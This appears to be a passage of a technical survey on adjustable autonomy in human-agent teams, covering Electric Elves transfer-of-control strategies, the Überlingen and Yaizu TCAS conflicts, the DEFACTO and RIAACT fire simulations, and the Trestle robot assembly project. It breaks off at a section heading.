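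These rules assume that the agent gave control away and is free to take it back. An operator who pauses a scout because a helicopter is coming has taken control, and a scout that resumed after six minutes of silence would defeat the purpose of the pause. A safety override therefore rules out any strategy that ends in A. Without coordination changes, that leaves only H, which is worth 0 in the example. But the scout can still use D once, at minute six, and leave the decision to the operator for good. This raises the value to about 3 and spares the carriers part of the wait. This analysis applies Scerri and colleagues' formulas to a kind of override they did not discuss or test.

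### Running the strategies in an office

The formulas treat the human's situation as fixed, but users move around. For the working system, Scerri and colleagues modeled each decision as a Markov decision process, in which every action leads to new situations with known probabilities and every situation or action has a reward or penalty. A standard algorithm calculates the best action for every situation in advance. A meeting had about 2,800 possible situations, which differed in the time, the user's location, who had control, whether the user had answered and how often the meeting had already been moved. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting, cancel it, or announce whether the user would attend.

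Three of the quantities in this model also describe what goes wrong in an override. Friday tracked what the team had originally expected, what the team expected now and what Friday itself expected. For example, a meeting might have been set for 3:00 and moved to 3:15, while Friday expected the user to arrive at 3:30, based on the user's location. Friday's score fell if the team's current expectation moved away from the original one, which discouraged needless postponements. The penalty for postponing depended on the number of earlier postponements, and a fourth was effectively forbidden. The score also fell if the team's current expectation differed from Friday's own, which encouraged Friday to correct its teammates. A recalled scout scored this way would have a reason to tell the carriers about its recall, even without a formal duty to do so.

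Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. The researchers report that none of the four serious failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Group members sent very few emails about late meetings, because the assistants passed on the news.

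The evidence is a comparison of the same small group before and after a software change. The users included the researchers themselves, and the paper does not report how many minutes attendees spent waiting under either version. The comparison does support the claim that the new method avoids the worst errors, since the old one had made several in ordinary use.

They also calculated what each strategy would be worth to the team in different circumstances:

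| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, passive participant, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

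Waiting without limit (H) was always the worst strategy, but its enormous losses result from the exponential penalty the researchers chose for waiting, so only the ranking is informative. Postponing the meeting after asking made little difference if the user was in the office, and was a waste if the user was away and unlikely to answer in the extra time. For a passive participant who was away from a large meeting, asking first was no better than letting Friday decide. The assistants' behaviour closely matched these rankings, except that they often postponed the meeting before asking.

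The assistants also held auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and somebody had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. Conditions hardly changed from one auction to the next, so for this decision the researchers replaced the Markov decision process with three lines of code for a single HA strategy. In three past auctions, the two versions would have closed the bidding within hours of each other.

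Longer strategies also help outside office meetings. In randomly generated problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. When waiting did very little harm, the agent did best to give the decision to the most capable decision-maker and leave it there. When waiting did a great deal of harm, the agent did best to give that decision-maker a short time to decide and then make the decision itself. The longer strategies, with up to eight steps, were mostly best between these extremes.

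The researchers varied how difficult it was to change the team's arrangements and counted how many of the 2,800 situations called for Friday to ask its user. The count was highest at intermediate difficulty and lower at both extremes. When moving a meeting is very easy, a wrong postponement does little harm, so Friday can make the decision. When moving it is very difficult, Friday can be confident that it should leave the meeting where it is, and it more often announces that the user will not attend. The right choice is unclear enough to justify an interruption only between these extremes. Making a team's plan easier to change can therefore either increase or reduce the number of questions its agents ask. The count rose and fell in a similar way when the researchers varied the value of the teammates' time.

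### Where the numbers come from

Every strategy depends on estimates of how good the decisions are, how fast the human responds and how much harm waiting does. In Electric Elves, the designers supplied most of these estimates. They set the average response time at five minutes for a user at an office computer, an hour for a user with a Palm device and two days for the question of whether to give a presentation. They assumed that the user's decision was between about as good as Friday's and ten times as good, and that any answer the user gave was correct. RIAACT, a later system, deals with human decisions that conflict with the team's plan.

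An agent that misjudges the response time can do worse by asking than by not asking. Suppose the scout in the example expects an answer in ten minutes on average and so waits up to six, but the operator is away from the console and takes an hour on average. The strategy is then worth about 2.9, less than the 4 the scout would have got by deciding at once. Overestimating the response time does less harm. If the operator takes only five minutes on average, a six-minute limit yields 7.3, while the best limit would yield 7.7. At least in this example, an agent that is unsure of its operator's response time should lean towards the slower estimate.

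Scerri and colleagues tested their system's sensitivity to the weights for postponing a meeting, for teammates' time and for the value of the meeting itself. Near the settings they used, small changes made little difference to Friday's behaviour. Elsewhere in the range, small changes sometimes altered it drastically, especially changes to the value of holding a meeting without the user. They warn that the right settings for other applications may fall in such a region. A designer could not tell from the Electric Elves results whether the right settings for a team of drones would.

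Users often knew things about themselves that the designers did not, such as that they always answer when they are in the office. Few people could express this as a probability, so the researchers let them set constraints instead. For example, a user could forbid Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime or from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. The algorithm then looked for the best strategy within these limits, avoiding any step that might lead to a forbidden situation. Combining the ten constraints that users had set eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 situations and shortened the calculation by 28%.

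A constraint of this kind has an advantage over an override because the agent can take it into account before making commitments to its teammates. If the operator has ruled out flying below 30 metres near the village, the scout will not offer the carriers a survey that requires flying that low.

The assistants also affected their users. Some began to arrive at meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked having their location on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on the project, lists privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons, along with adjustable autonomy. The early arrivals are also a problem for the model, because its estimates of people's behaviour gradually go out of date as people adapt to the software.

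### Many agents, one person

The 2002 model deals with one decision at a time. Scerri and colleagues recognised this as a limitation, because a person who receives many questions at once will answer each one more slowly. Agents that each have a good reason to ask can therefore together make the operator almost useless to all of them. If questions from two other drones raise the operator's average response time from ten minutes to thirty, the scout's best time limit falls from six minutes to two. Asking is then worth only 4.2, barely more than the 4 the scout gets by deciding alone.

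*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) extended the approach to large groups of unmanned aircraft with only a few human supervisors. A separate program moves around the group and, for each coordination decision, either gets human input or makes the decision itself, so that a slow reply does not hold up the team.

The same problem now arises with language-model agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) builds on the 2002 model and studies several agents that compete for one person's attention when they have questions. An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer itself. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which an agent that needs approval for a risky step receives an estimated waiting time and can work on other tasks.

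Both designs keep the agent that asked from sitting idle, but a teammate that needs the result of the pending step still has to wait. A scout can photograph the riverbank while the operator thinks, but the carriers still hover while they wait. If the scout passed on the estimated waiting time, the carriers could land when the wait was expected to be long.

It also helps to know whether anybody is there to answer. The long-running research agents in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) can check whether a person is attending to a pause, so an agent with nobody attached can stop instead of running up costs indefinitely. In terms of the 2002 model, the agent no longer has to guess the response probability. The system never automatically approves permission requests or high-risk confirmations, however much autonomy the user has granted. The team cannot treat silence as consent for those steps,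 so it needs another way to limit the damage of a long wait.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) also covers the case where the human takes over without being asked. Its rule compares the expected future costs of human and autonomous control, and includes an estimate of how inclined the person is to override. A more attentive person will step in for a smaller advantage. If the carriers had such an estimate for the scout's operator, they could keep a larger battery reserve whenever a takeover looked likely.

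*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using transfer-of-control strategies to govern when today's agents act, ask, seek authorisation or return control. To do that, the models behind these strategies would also have to account for whether the human is available, what the agent has permission to do, how uncertain its tools' results are and whether an action can be undone. Reversibility could shorten many waits. If the scout's choice of landing site can still be changed until the carriers begin their descent, the scout can choose at once, tell the carriers that the choice is provisional and let the operator correct it on the way.

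## Orders that contradict a coordinated plan

An operator can correct an agent's choice later only if the teammates still have time to adjust. On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller saw that a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing freighter were about to collide over southern Germany and ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, collision-avoidance computers on the two aircraft announced "climb" to the Tupolev's crew and "descend" to the Boeing's. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed the computer, so both aircraft descended. They collided near the town of Überlingen 43 seconds after the controller's order, and all 71 people on board died.

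The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the accident from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar data. According to its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the controller's order would have prevented the collision if the computers had not reacted, and the computers' instructions would have prevented it if both crews had followed them. Each aircraft corresponds to an agent, the computers' pair of manoeuvres to the team's plan, and the controller's order to an override. The comparison is inexact because the instructions went to human pilots, who could choose which to follow.

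### How two aircraft agree on opposite manoeuvres

The computers belonged to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Each unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to work out how far away the other aircraft are and how fast they are approaching, and recalculates the time to closest approach every second. At cruising height, a spoken "traffic, traffic" warns the crew when less than 48 seconds remain. The crew should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. When less than 35 seconds remain, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, in the basic case an instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves and should begin it within five seconds.

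If both aircraft carry the system, their computers coordinate the advisories so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend", according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a page of lessons from the Überlingen accident by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Both aircraft were cruising at about 36,000 feet, with the Boeing roughly 50 feet lower. The program avoids manoeuvres that would make the aircraft cross each other's altitude, so the Boeing got "descend" and the Tupolev "climb".

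TCAS works independently of ground equipment so that it still protects aircraft when air traffic control fails. As a result, its computers could not take the controller's order into account. The controller could not see the advisories because the automatic link for sending them to the ground was not in use, so only the pilots could report them, by radio.

### The last 50 seconds

The report's appendices, which open with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, set out what happened in each cockpit:

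| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller orders a fast descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 38 | Crew begins to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS announces "climb"; crew keeps descending | TCAS announces "descend"; crew complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order; crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS announces "increase descent" |
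| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS announces "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The main text of the report puts the start of the Tupolev's descent two seconds later, at the same moment as the "climb" advisory. Either way, the crew had already accepted the order when the advisory came. A copilot sitting behind the two pilots, with no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was announcing a climb. The instructor in command answered, "He [the controller] is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?", and mentioned the "climb" announcement again a few seconds before the collision, but nobody took up the point.

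The BFU suggests three possible reasons for the instructor's decision, which may have combined. The instructor may have trusted air traffic control too much to question it, doubted that an advisory justified disobeying a controller, or not known that the other aircraft normally receives the opposite advisory. The investigators assume that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller's order had not come first.

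The Boeing's crew did not report its descent until 23 seconds after the advisory. The captain was flying the manoeuvre alone because the copilot had just gone to the lavatory, and the controller was using the radio frequency to talk to the Tupolev. By then, the controller had seen the Tupolev start down, considered the problem solved and moved to another workstation to deal with a delayed Airbus. A call from the Airbus overlapped with the Boeing's report, and the controller did not hear it. Even if the controller had noticed both descents, there might not have been enough time to find a workable order.

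### Why one changed action defeated both solutions

Whether a climb or a descent is safe for one aircraft depends on what the other does:

| | Boeing descends | Boeing climbs |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs** | They separate (the TCAS plan) | They stay at similar heights |
| **Tupolev descends** | They stay at similar heights (what happened) | They separate |

For the plan to work, exactly one of the two aircraft must climb while the other descends. Two of the four possible combinations meet this constraint. Changing one aircraft's action turns a safe combination into a dangerous one, but changing both produces the other safe combination. The controller could therefore have reversed the TCAS plan safely, but only by ordering the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to climb.

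The controller's order depended on the Boeing staying level while the Tupolev passed below it, a combination that was not in the table. The order was late but would have worked. It became dangerous when the Boeing began its own descent, about nine seconds after the controller started to speak.

Two descending aircraft may still avoid a collision if one descends faster, but the BFU writes that after the crew's decision the outcome "was left to chance". Because the Boeing was still in danger after 14 seconds, TCAS announced "increase descent", and when the Boeing's crew complied, the altitude difference between the two aircraft shrank. The computers coordinate the original climb and descent commands, but each issues stronger commands such as this one independently.

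The TCAS version on board, version 7, could reverse an advisory if a crew flew the wrong way. To prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust, its designers had set four conditions:

- The new direction had to promise more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the original advisory.
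- At least four seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.

The two aircraft never met all of these conditions. Aircraft that descend side by side may not get 100 feet apart until it is too late, so the safeguard could fail when one crew's disobedience had made it necessary. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. In simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, the modified program issued a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

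TCAS advisories only tell crews to change height, so an order to turn left or right does not contradict them. The manufacturer's guide allowed pilots to follow both a controller's clearance and an advisory where they could, for example by climbing while still lining up with a runway. An override conflicts with a plan only if it changes something the plan fixed. But in aviation, a controller who knows about an advisory should not try to change the aircraft's path at all. International procedures already required this in 2002, but they depended on the pilot reporting the advisory, and the controller at Überlingen did not hear the report.

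### The other causes

The order came at least a minute too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft. The controller, who worked for the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide in Zurich, was handling the whole airspace alone. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The controller was using two workstations with different radio frequencies, and the Airbus took up much of the controller's attention because a faulty telephone line prevented calls to its destination airport.

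Technicians were also working on the radar system that night. They had disconnected the main telephone lines and the visual alert that would have shown the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. A German controller in Karlsruhe got an alert two minutes before the collision, but colleagues there tried eleven times to reach Zurich without success. Skyguide later accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

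The rules for pilots were unclear. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, let pilots use their best judgement in a traffic conflict. The manufacturer described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which could mean that pilots should rely on it only when no controller was available, or that it should take over when the controller had failed to keep aircraft apart. The Tupolev's flight manual was closer to the first reading and gave controllers' instructions the highest priority, but another passage prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. The Boeing's operator used clearer American guidance, which put the advisory first. The FAA concludes that each crew did what its airline had trained it to do.

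Three of the countries involved asked the BFU to publish their objections with the report. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, wanted more emphasis on the failings of the air traffic company. Switzerland pointed out that the Tupolev descended through its assigned height of 35,000 feet at about 1,900 feet per minute, and wanted this listed as an immediate cause. The collision happened 110 feet below that height.

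The Tupolev had only just begun to leave 36,000 feet when TCAS first announced "climb", but Russia argued that the crew could not follow the advisory because the plane was already at 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above it. The controller had also told the crew that this traffic was to their right, when it was to their left.

Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision because it was on the same frequency and had heard the orders to the Tupolev. That is true in hindsight, but the Boeing's pilots would have had to disobey their own TCAS advisory on a guess that the Tupolev's crew would keep disobeying theirs. If the Tupolev's crew had then obeyed TCAS, both aircraft would have climbed. The BFU found that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly.

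### The near miss over Japan

A similar conflict had occurred 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, near the city of Yaizu, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing through the path of another of the airline's planes, a DC-10 cruising at 37,000 feet. According to the FAA, the controller confused the two flight numbers and told the 747 to descend. At the same time, TCAS announced "climb" to the 747 and "descend" to the DC-10. If the order had gone to the DC-10, as the controller intended, it would have matched the TCAS plan.

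The 747's captain could see the DC-10 and believed that the controller had considered the whole traffic situation, so the 747 descended, as did the DC-10. The ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), published by Eurocontrol, estimates that the aircraft passed 130 feet apart, 36 seconds after the first advisories. Fullbrook (2002) gives the distance as only 10 metres. The crews avoided a collision by sight at the last moment, with the DC-10 pulling up and the 747 diving beneath it. The sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously. If the 747 had followed its advisory, it would have been at 37,800 feet at the closest approach, well above the DC-10.

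The 747's captain and the instructor at Überlingen were both mistaken about what the controller knew. A controller normally sees more traffic than a pilot does, so obedience is reasonable on most flights. Once TCAS has issued an advisory, however, the controller may not know the most important fact, that the other aircraft has started to manoeuvre.

In an interim report, Japan's investigators blamed communication errors and the manoeuvre against the automatic warning, and called for a study of how pilots react to such warnings (The Japan Times, *JAL near collision report released*, 2001). The report came more than a year before the Überlingen collision, but the investigators' recommendations to ICAO were not ready until a few weeks after it.

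### Changes to the rules and the software

In October 2002, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow an advisory regardless of what a controller says before, during or after it. ICAO adopted clearer rules in March 2003, which took effect that November. Pilots must now follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's order, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Seeing the other aircraft is no longer a reason to ignore the advisory. Visibility at Yaizu was excellent, but investigators found that pilots at that height and speed can hardly judge another aircraft's movement until it is very close.

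The rule to obey TCAS protects both aircraft only if both crews follow it. The crews may work for different airlines and have trained in different countries, so the BFU also asked ICAO to check that airlines everywhere train their crews to respond the same way.

The software changes covered the case in which a crew still flies the wrong way. Version 7.1, published in June 2008, can reverse advisories in more situations where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. If one crew descends against a "climb" advisory, the program can now change the other crew's advisory to "climb", which moves the pair to the other safe combination in the table. The version on board at Yaizu could not reverse an advisory in that situation. Version 7.1 is now mandatory in Europe.

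The BFU also recommended sending advisories automatically to the controller's screen. In terms of joint commitments, the rule specifies which plan each aircraft should keep, the new software repairs the plan after a breach, and the automatic link would let the controller, who is outside the team, know that a plan exists.

### When human input cost buildings

TCAS can be given priority over controllers because it does one narrow task with good data, but in many teams the human may well be right. Schurr, Tambe and others studied such a case in DEFACTO, a simulated city where a human incident commander and a team of fire engines try to stop fires before they spread. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005), in *The DEFACTO System for Human Omnipresence to Coordinate Agent Teams*, gave the commander a map of the whole city, a list of the tasks that agents had passed on and a three-dimensional view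 of the scene to walk around in. Each fire engine had a software assistant that handled its teamwork.

Three people took part. They used three transfer-of-control strategies, which the researchers compared with a team that had no human help:

- In "human only", the person made the decisions.
- In "agent, then human", each agent acted individually and passed on any task that it could not perform immediately.
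- In "team, then human", the agents first tried to solve the problem as a team and passed on what they could not solve.

Teams had 4, 6 or 10 fire engines. Every run started with the same fires and the same damage, and each result was an average of three runs. The score was the number of buildings saved:

| Participant | With 4 engines | Going from 4 to 6 engines | With 10 engines |
|---|---|---|---|
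| 1 | Human help improved on the team alone | No drop reported | Team alone did best |
| 2 | Human help improved on the team alone | Both mixed strategies saved fewer buildings | Team alone did not beat every strategy |
| 3 | Human help improved on the team alone, though only somewhat | Both mixed strategies saved fewer buildings | Team alone did best |

"Team, then human" saved more buildings than "human only" for all three people when there were four engines. "Agent, then human" sometimes did even better, which surprised the researchers, but no strategy was best in every case.

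The drop between four and six engines is surprising, since two more fire engines ought to help. The team without a human kept improving as it grew, so Schurr and colleagues attribute the drop to human involvement. The experiment does not show whether the commanders made worse decisions with more engines or took longer over them. Either is plausible, because more engines mean more tasks on the list. With three people and three runs per result, the exact ranking of the strategies could easily change in a repeat. But the data are enough to show that the same person's input can help a small team and harm a larger one.

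In these experiments the agents treated a human decision as final. They had no way to object if a commander sent an engine to the wrong fire.

### RIAACT and the option to resolve

*RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008), short for Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time, lets a team try to settle a disagreement with a human commander before acting, rather than blindly accepting or rejecting the commander's input. The approach is based on the premise that a commander may understand the whole disaster better than the agents do, but cannot always get an accurate, current picture of what each agent faces.

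The model puts each team decision in one of seven states:

- The agents have control of the decision.
- The human has control of the decision.
- The agents have decided, and the human agrees.
- The agents have decided, and the human disagrees.
- The human has decided, and the agents have no objection.
- The human has decided, and the agents object.
- The task is finished.

The agents object only if they believe the human's decision will substantially reduce the team's reward. If they do not know enough to judge, the model treats them as having no objection.

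The team can change the state of the decision through four actions: transferring control, making a decision, resolving a disagreement or executing the decision. Each action takes an uncertain amount of time, and the team earns a reward only if it finishes before a deadline, Δ. The solution is a policy π*(s, t), which gives the best action for every state s and time t. The best response to the same disagreement can therefore be discussion early on and immediate action later.

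The office assistants in Electric Elves also accounted for time in their plans, but they divided it into steps. When a deadline is seconds away, long steps could skip the moment when the best action changes, and very short steps would create too many situations to calculate. RIAACT instead treats time as continuous.

In the researchers' example, resolving a disagreement takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. If the human has control, the human should decide as long as more than 3.6 seconds remain. With less time left, the agents should take over because they decide faster, though less well on average. If the agents have decided and the human disagrees, they should try to resolve the disagreement only if at least 14.8 seconds remain.

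This last threshold follows from the rewards. The agents' decision is worth 6 buildings if the human agrees with it and 5 if not, and missing the deadline is worth nothing. So trying to resolve the disagreement is worthwhile only if the chance of finishing in time is above 5/6, or about 83%. With the assumed durations, that chance reaches 5/6 when a little over 14 seconds remain, close to the published figure.

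Schurr and colleagues chose these rewards themselves, and two of them were probably swapped in print. They give the human's decision a value of 6 if the agents agree and 7.5 if they object, which would make resolving an objection pointless, but elsewhere they write that resolving leads to a higher reward.

RIAACT also prevents several agents from arguing with the human at once. The policy is a team plan, and an agent that detects a disagreement starts a joint commitment to resolve it. Whoever finds that the disagreement is settled, or that the team cannot settle it, must tell the others. During the discussion, teammates know that the decision is in doubt, which is information the Boeing's crew lacked about the Tupolev.

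### The test with a simulated commander

Schurr and colleagues tested the RIAACT policy in DEFACTO with six fire engines. A simulated human had already made a decision, and the agents had found a reason to object. The researchers compared following RIAACT with always accepting the human's decision and always rejecting it. They tried five distributions for the time needed to resolve the disagreement, with averages from 3 to 12 seconds, and ran the simulation 50 times for each setting.

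RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed response. Its advantage shrank as resolving the disagreement took longer, because the team was less likely to finish before the deadline. The gain was smallest, though still statistically significant (p = 0.016), when resolution took 12 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2. That gain is puzzling because the fires apparently became uncontrollable after 8.7 seconds, and the team would resolve the disagreement by then only about once in twenty attempts. The paper does not explain why RIAACT still helped when resolution was so slow.

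The researchers also set the chance that an objection was useful at 0.5, and that choice favours resolving. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, and a wrong decision or a missed deadline is worth 0. Let q be the chance that the objection is right and r the chance of settling the matter correctly in time. Accepting the order is then worth 1 − q, rejecting it is worth q, and resolving is worth r. Resolving is best when:

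r > max(q, 1 − q)

With q = 0.5, this only requires r to be above 0.5, the lowest possible threshold. If nine out of ten objections were right, resolving would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to beat rejecting the order. In this simplified model, a team whose objections are nearly always right or nearly always wrong gains little from discussion.

The test therefore supports only the conclusion that checking is better than a fixed rule when agents and humans are about equally likely to be right and there is enough time. Experiments with people would be needed to find out how often real agents' objections are right and how long real commanders take to consider them. RIAACT models how long the two sides take to reach agreement and what that agreement is worth, but not how they should reach it.

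### Following the plan or questioning the order

The formula also shows why aviation settled on a fixed rule. A crew has about 35 seconds after the advisory and has to begin the manoeuvre within five, so r is close to zero. The BFU rejects consulting the controller at that point because the delay increases the risk. The value of q is high because the other aircraft is probably already flying its half of the plan. The advisory is usually the right one to follow because it matches what the other crew is doing, even if its source is no better than the order's.

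Pausing to discuss an order also affects the teammate. In the fire simulation, the other engines can keep fighting their own fires while one decision is in doubt. But an aircraft that flies level while its crew discusses the order has already departed from the plan, and the other crew has to manoeuvre without knowing what it will do next. A fixed rule avoids this uncertainty because regulators have settled the disagreement in advance for every crew.

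How an agent should respond therefore depends on the time left before the deadline, whether teammates have already begun to act on the plan, and whether a new instruction can reach all of them. Suppose the two carriers are approaching the village from opposite sides, and their programs have agreed that one will pass above the other. The operator, who does not know this, orders the upper carrier to descend. If the carriers will meet in five seconds, the upper one should keep to the agreement and report the conflict. If it has three minutes, it should ask the operator, who may have seen a power line and can then order the two carriers to swap heights.

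Unlike airliners, drones can stop in mid-air. If both carriers can hover safely a good distance apart, the upper one does not have to choose between disobeying the operator and endangering its teammate. It can tell the other carrier to hold as well, and both can wait while the operator decides. Stopping only one would be less safe, since the other might still be flying towards it.

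## Taking manual control of one robot and handing it back

An operator who sees one of the hovering carriers drifting towards a power line may take the controls and fly it clear by hand. This has little effect on the other carrier, which can stay in the air on its own. Taking over a robot is more disruptive when robots are building something together. One may be holding a part still while another pushes against it, so a person who takes over either robot also takes over a job that its partner is relying on.

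Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied such takeovers in the Trestle project, in which three robots assembled a square frame. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger et al., 2006) describes their method, sliding autonomy. In this form of adjustable autonomy, the robots and a remote operator can pass control of single tasks back and forth while the work continues.

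### A crane, an arm and a pair of cameras

The frame has four beams and four connectors, or nodes. The nodes stand on casters to roughly imitate weightlessness, so an unbraced node rolls away if a robot pushes a beam into it. A robot called the Crane braces the node by lowering a hollow square over it. The Mobile Manipulator, an arm on a wheeled base, inserts the beam. The Roving Eye carries the team's only cameras and reports where everything is. Every joint needs all three robots, and none can replace another, so STEAM's search for a substitute would find none.

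One person can follow everything a single robot does, but not everything a team does. Sellner and colleagues name three problems that result:

1. The robots have to work out when to ask for help, because the operator may not have noticed the trouble.
2. The operator has to understand the scene quickly on arrival, which engineers call gaining situational awareness.
3. The robots that are still running on their own have to stay coordinated during and after the takeover.

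### Before the operator touches the controls

The Trestle software decides whether to ask by comparing two expected times, one if the robot makes the next attempt and one if the person does. For the robot, the calculation is:

E(robot) = p · s + (1 − p) · (f + E(next))

p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, s is how long a successful attempt takes, and f is how long a failed one takes. E(next) is the expected time to finish after a failure, whoever makes the next attempt. The software estimates these values from past attempts, separately for each operator and for each number of earlier failures.

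Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of first attempts, taking 60 seconds when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, and the operator would need 90 seconds to do the same task. If the operator takes over after a failure, the expected time is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (100 + 90) = 86 seconds, which is less than 90, so the robot should try first. If its chance of success drops to 50% after a failure, a second attempt has an expected time of 125 seconds, so it should ask for help.

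The comparison covers only the task itself and leaves out the time the partners spend waiting. It also ignores how busy the operator is, so several robots may request help at once and then stand idle. Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022), in *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, show that scheduling one operator is hard even when the robots have independent missions. Before each scheduled manual task, whichever of the robot and the operator is ready first waits for the other. Finding the schedule that finishes all missions soonest is NP-hard, and an exact solver's running time rose from about 8 seconds for two robots with eight tasks each to about 296 seconds for three robots with 15 tasks each.

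An operator who does respond may misread the situation. Sellner and colleagues tested this with 32 people, who played a video game between trials to simulate being busy elsewhere. In each trial, participants saw a recording of an attempt to insert a beam and had to identify which of seven faults had made the robot ask for help. The researchers varied the recording from a still image to 20 seconds, and the display from one camera to three cameras plus a computer drawing of the beam and node.

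People answered fastest with the Roving Eye's video and the drawing, after 5 to 10 seconds of playback. They took longer with a still image, even though they had to watch a clip to the end before answering. They were most accurate after 20 seconds of playback, and with the extra cameras. The experiment stopped at the diagnosis and left out the time an operator would lose by repairing the wrong fault, so it probably understates the value of the longer recording.

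### Taking over part of a task

In Trestle, nearly every task has an action part, which moves the robot, and a monitoring part, which detects failure or completion. A person can take over either part. When the arm inserts a beam, the remaining gap is about the same size as the error in the camera measurements, so the software sometimes cannot tell whether the beam is in. The arm can then keep working while a person watches the video and decides when the insertion is complete.

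The split can also be reversed. If the Roving Eye loses sight of one of the bar codes that mark important objects, its software searches blindly in a grid. A person has a better idea of where to look but cannot easily tell when the software has recognised the code, so the person steers the camera and the software reports success. The wheels stay under automatic control, so the other robots can still rely on the Roving Eye's position.

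A takeover can go wrong if two people try to control the same robot at once. Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2026), in *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination*, prevent conflicting commands with control leases, which reserve a robot for one operator at a time. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) proposes displays that show who controls which robot or subtask and whether the current plan is still valid. Both approaches are aimed at the people involved, but the partner robots need the same information in a form their programs can use.

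### Partners that continue and partners that pause

The Trestle robots keep working by watching for the result of the manual task, a check the carriers didn't have on their recalled scout. If the operator braces a node with the Crane, the Roving Eye keeps tracking the Crane and detects when the brace is in place. The Mobile Manipulator then approaches with the beam, the Roving Eye turns to the beam's tip, and the Crane stays where it is. The operator can brace the node in any way that works and doesn't have to announce when the job is done.

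The arm steers by position data from the Roving Eye's camera, so it would lose that data if an operator turned the camera away while the arm was inserting a beam. The software normally keeps the Roving Eye in place until the beam is in, but the operator may not know that it has to stay there.

In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a group of small robots surrounds a large object and pushes it to its destination. An operator can move one robot by dragging its virtual copy on a tablet. If its group is transporting an object, the other robots pause until it reaches its new position. If the group is doing anything else, the move doesn't affect its teammates. When a robot breaks the formation during a push, the group closes in on the object again before resuming the push.

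The pause prevents the remaining robots from pushing unevenly and keeps the object still while the operator's robot gets into place. It also makes the rest of the group wait for one robot. If four robots are pushing and the move takes 20 seconds, the other three lose a minute of robot time between them, plus whatever they need to regroup. That seems reasonable for a small correction, but if the operator wants the robot for several minutes, it would be better to release it from the group and let the others reorganise. The rule as described also sets no limit on the pause, so an obstacle in the selected robot's path could stop the transport indefinitely.

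Patel and colleagues did not measure these effects. Their 18 participants worked in pairs with nine robots and compared four ways of displaying information, all with the same pause rule. If two operators moved the same robot, it followed the later command.

Pausing is safe in this system because the object rests on the floor. Robots holding a beam in the air would have to keep supporting it, and the Crane in Trestle does its job by standing still and gripping the node. A robot that supports something must therefore hold its position and its load when paused. Partners can also adjust instead of stopping. In a demonstration from *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), an operator alternated between steering eight drones together and steering one alone, while an algorithm kept all eight connected as a group.

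### Giving the robot back

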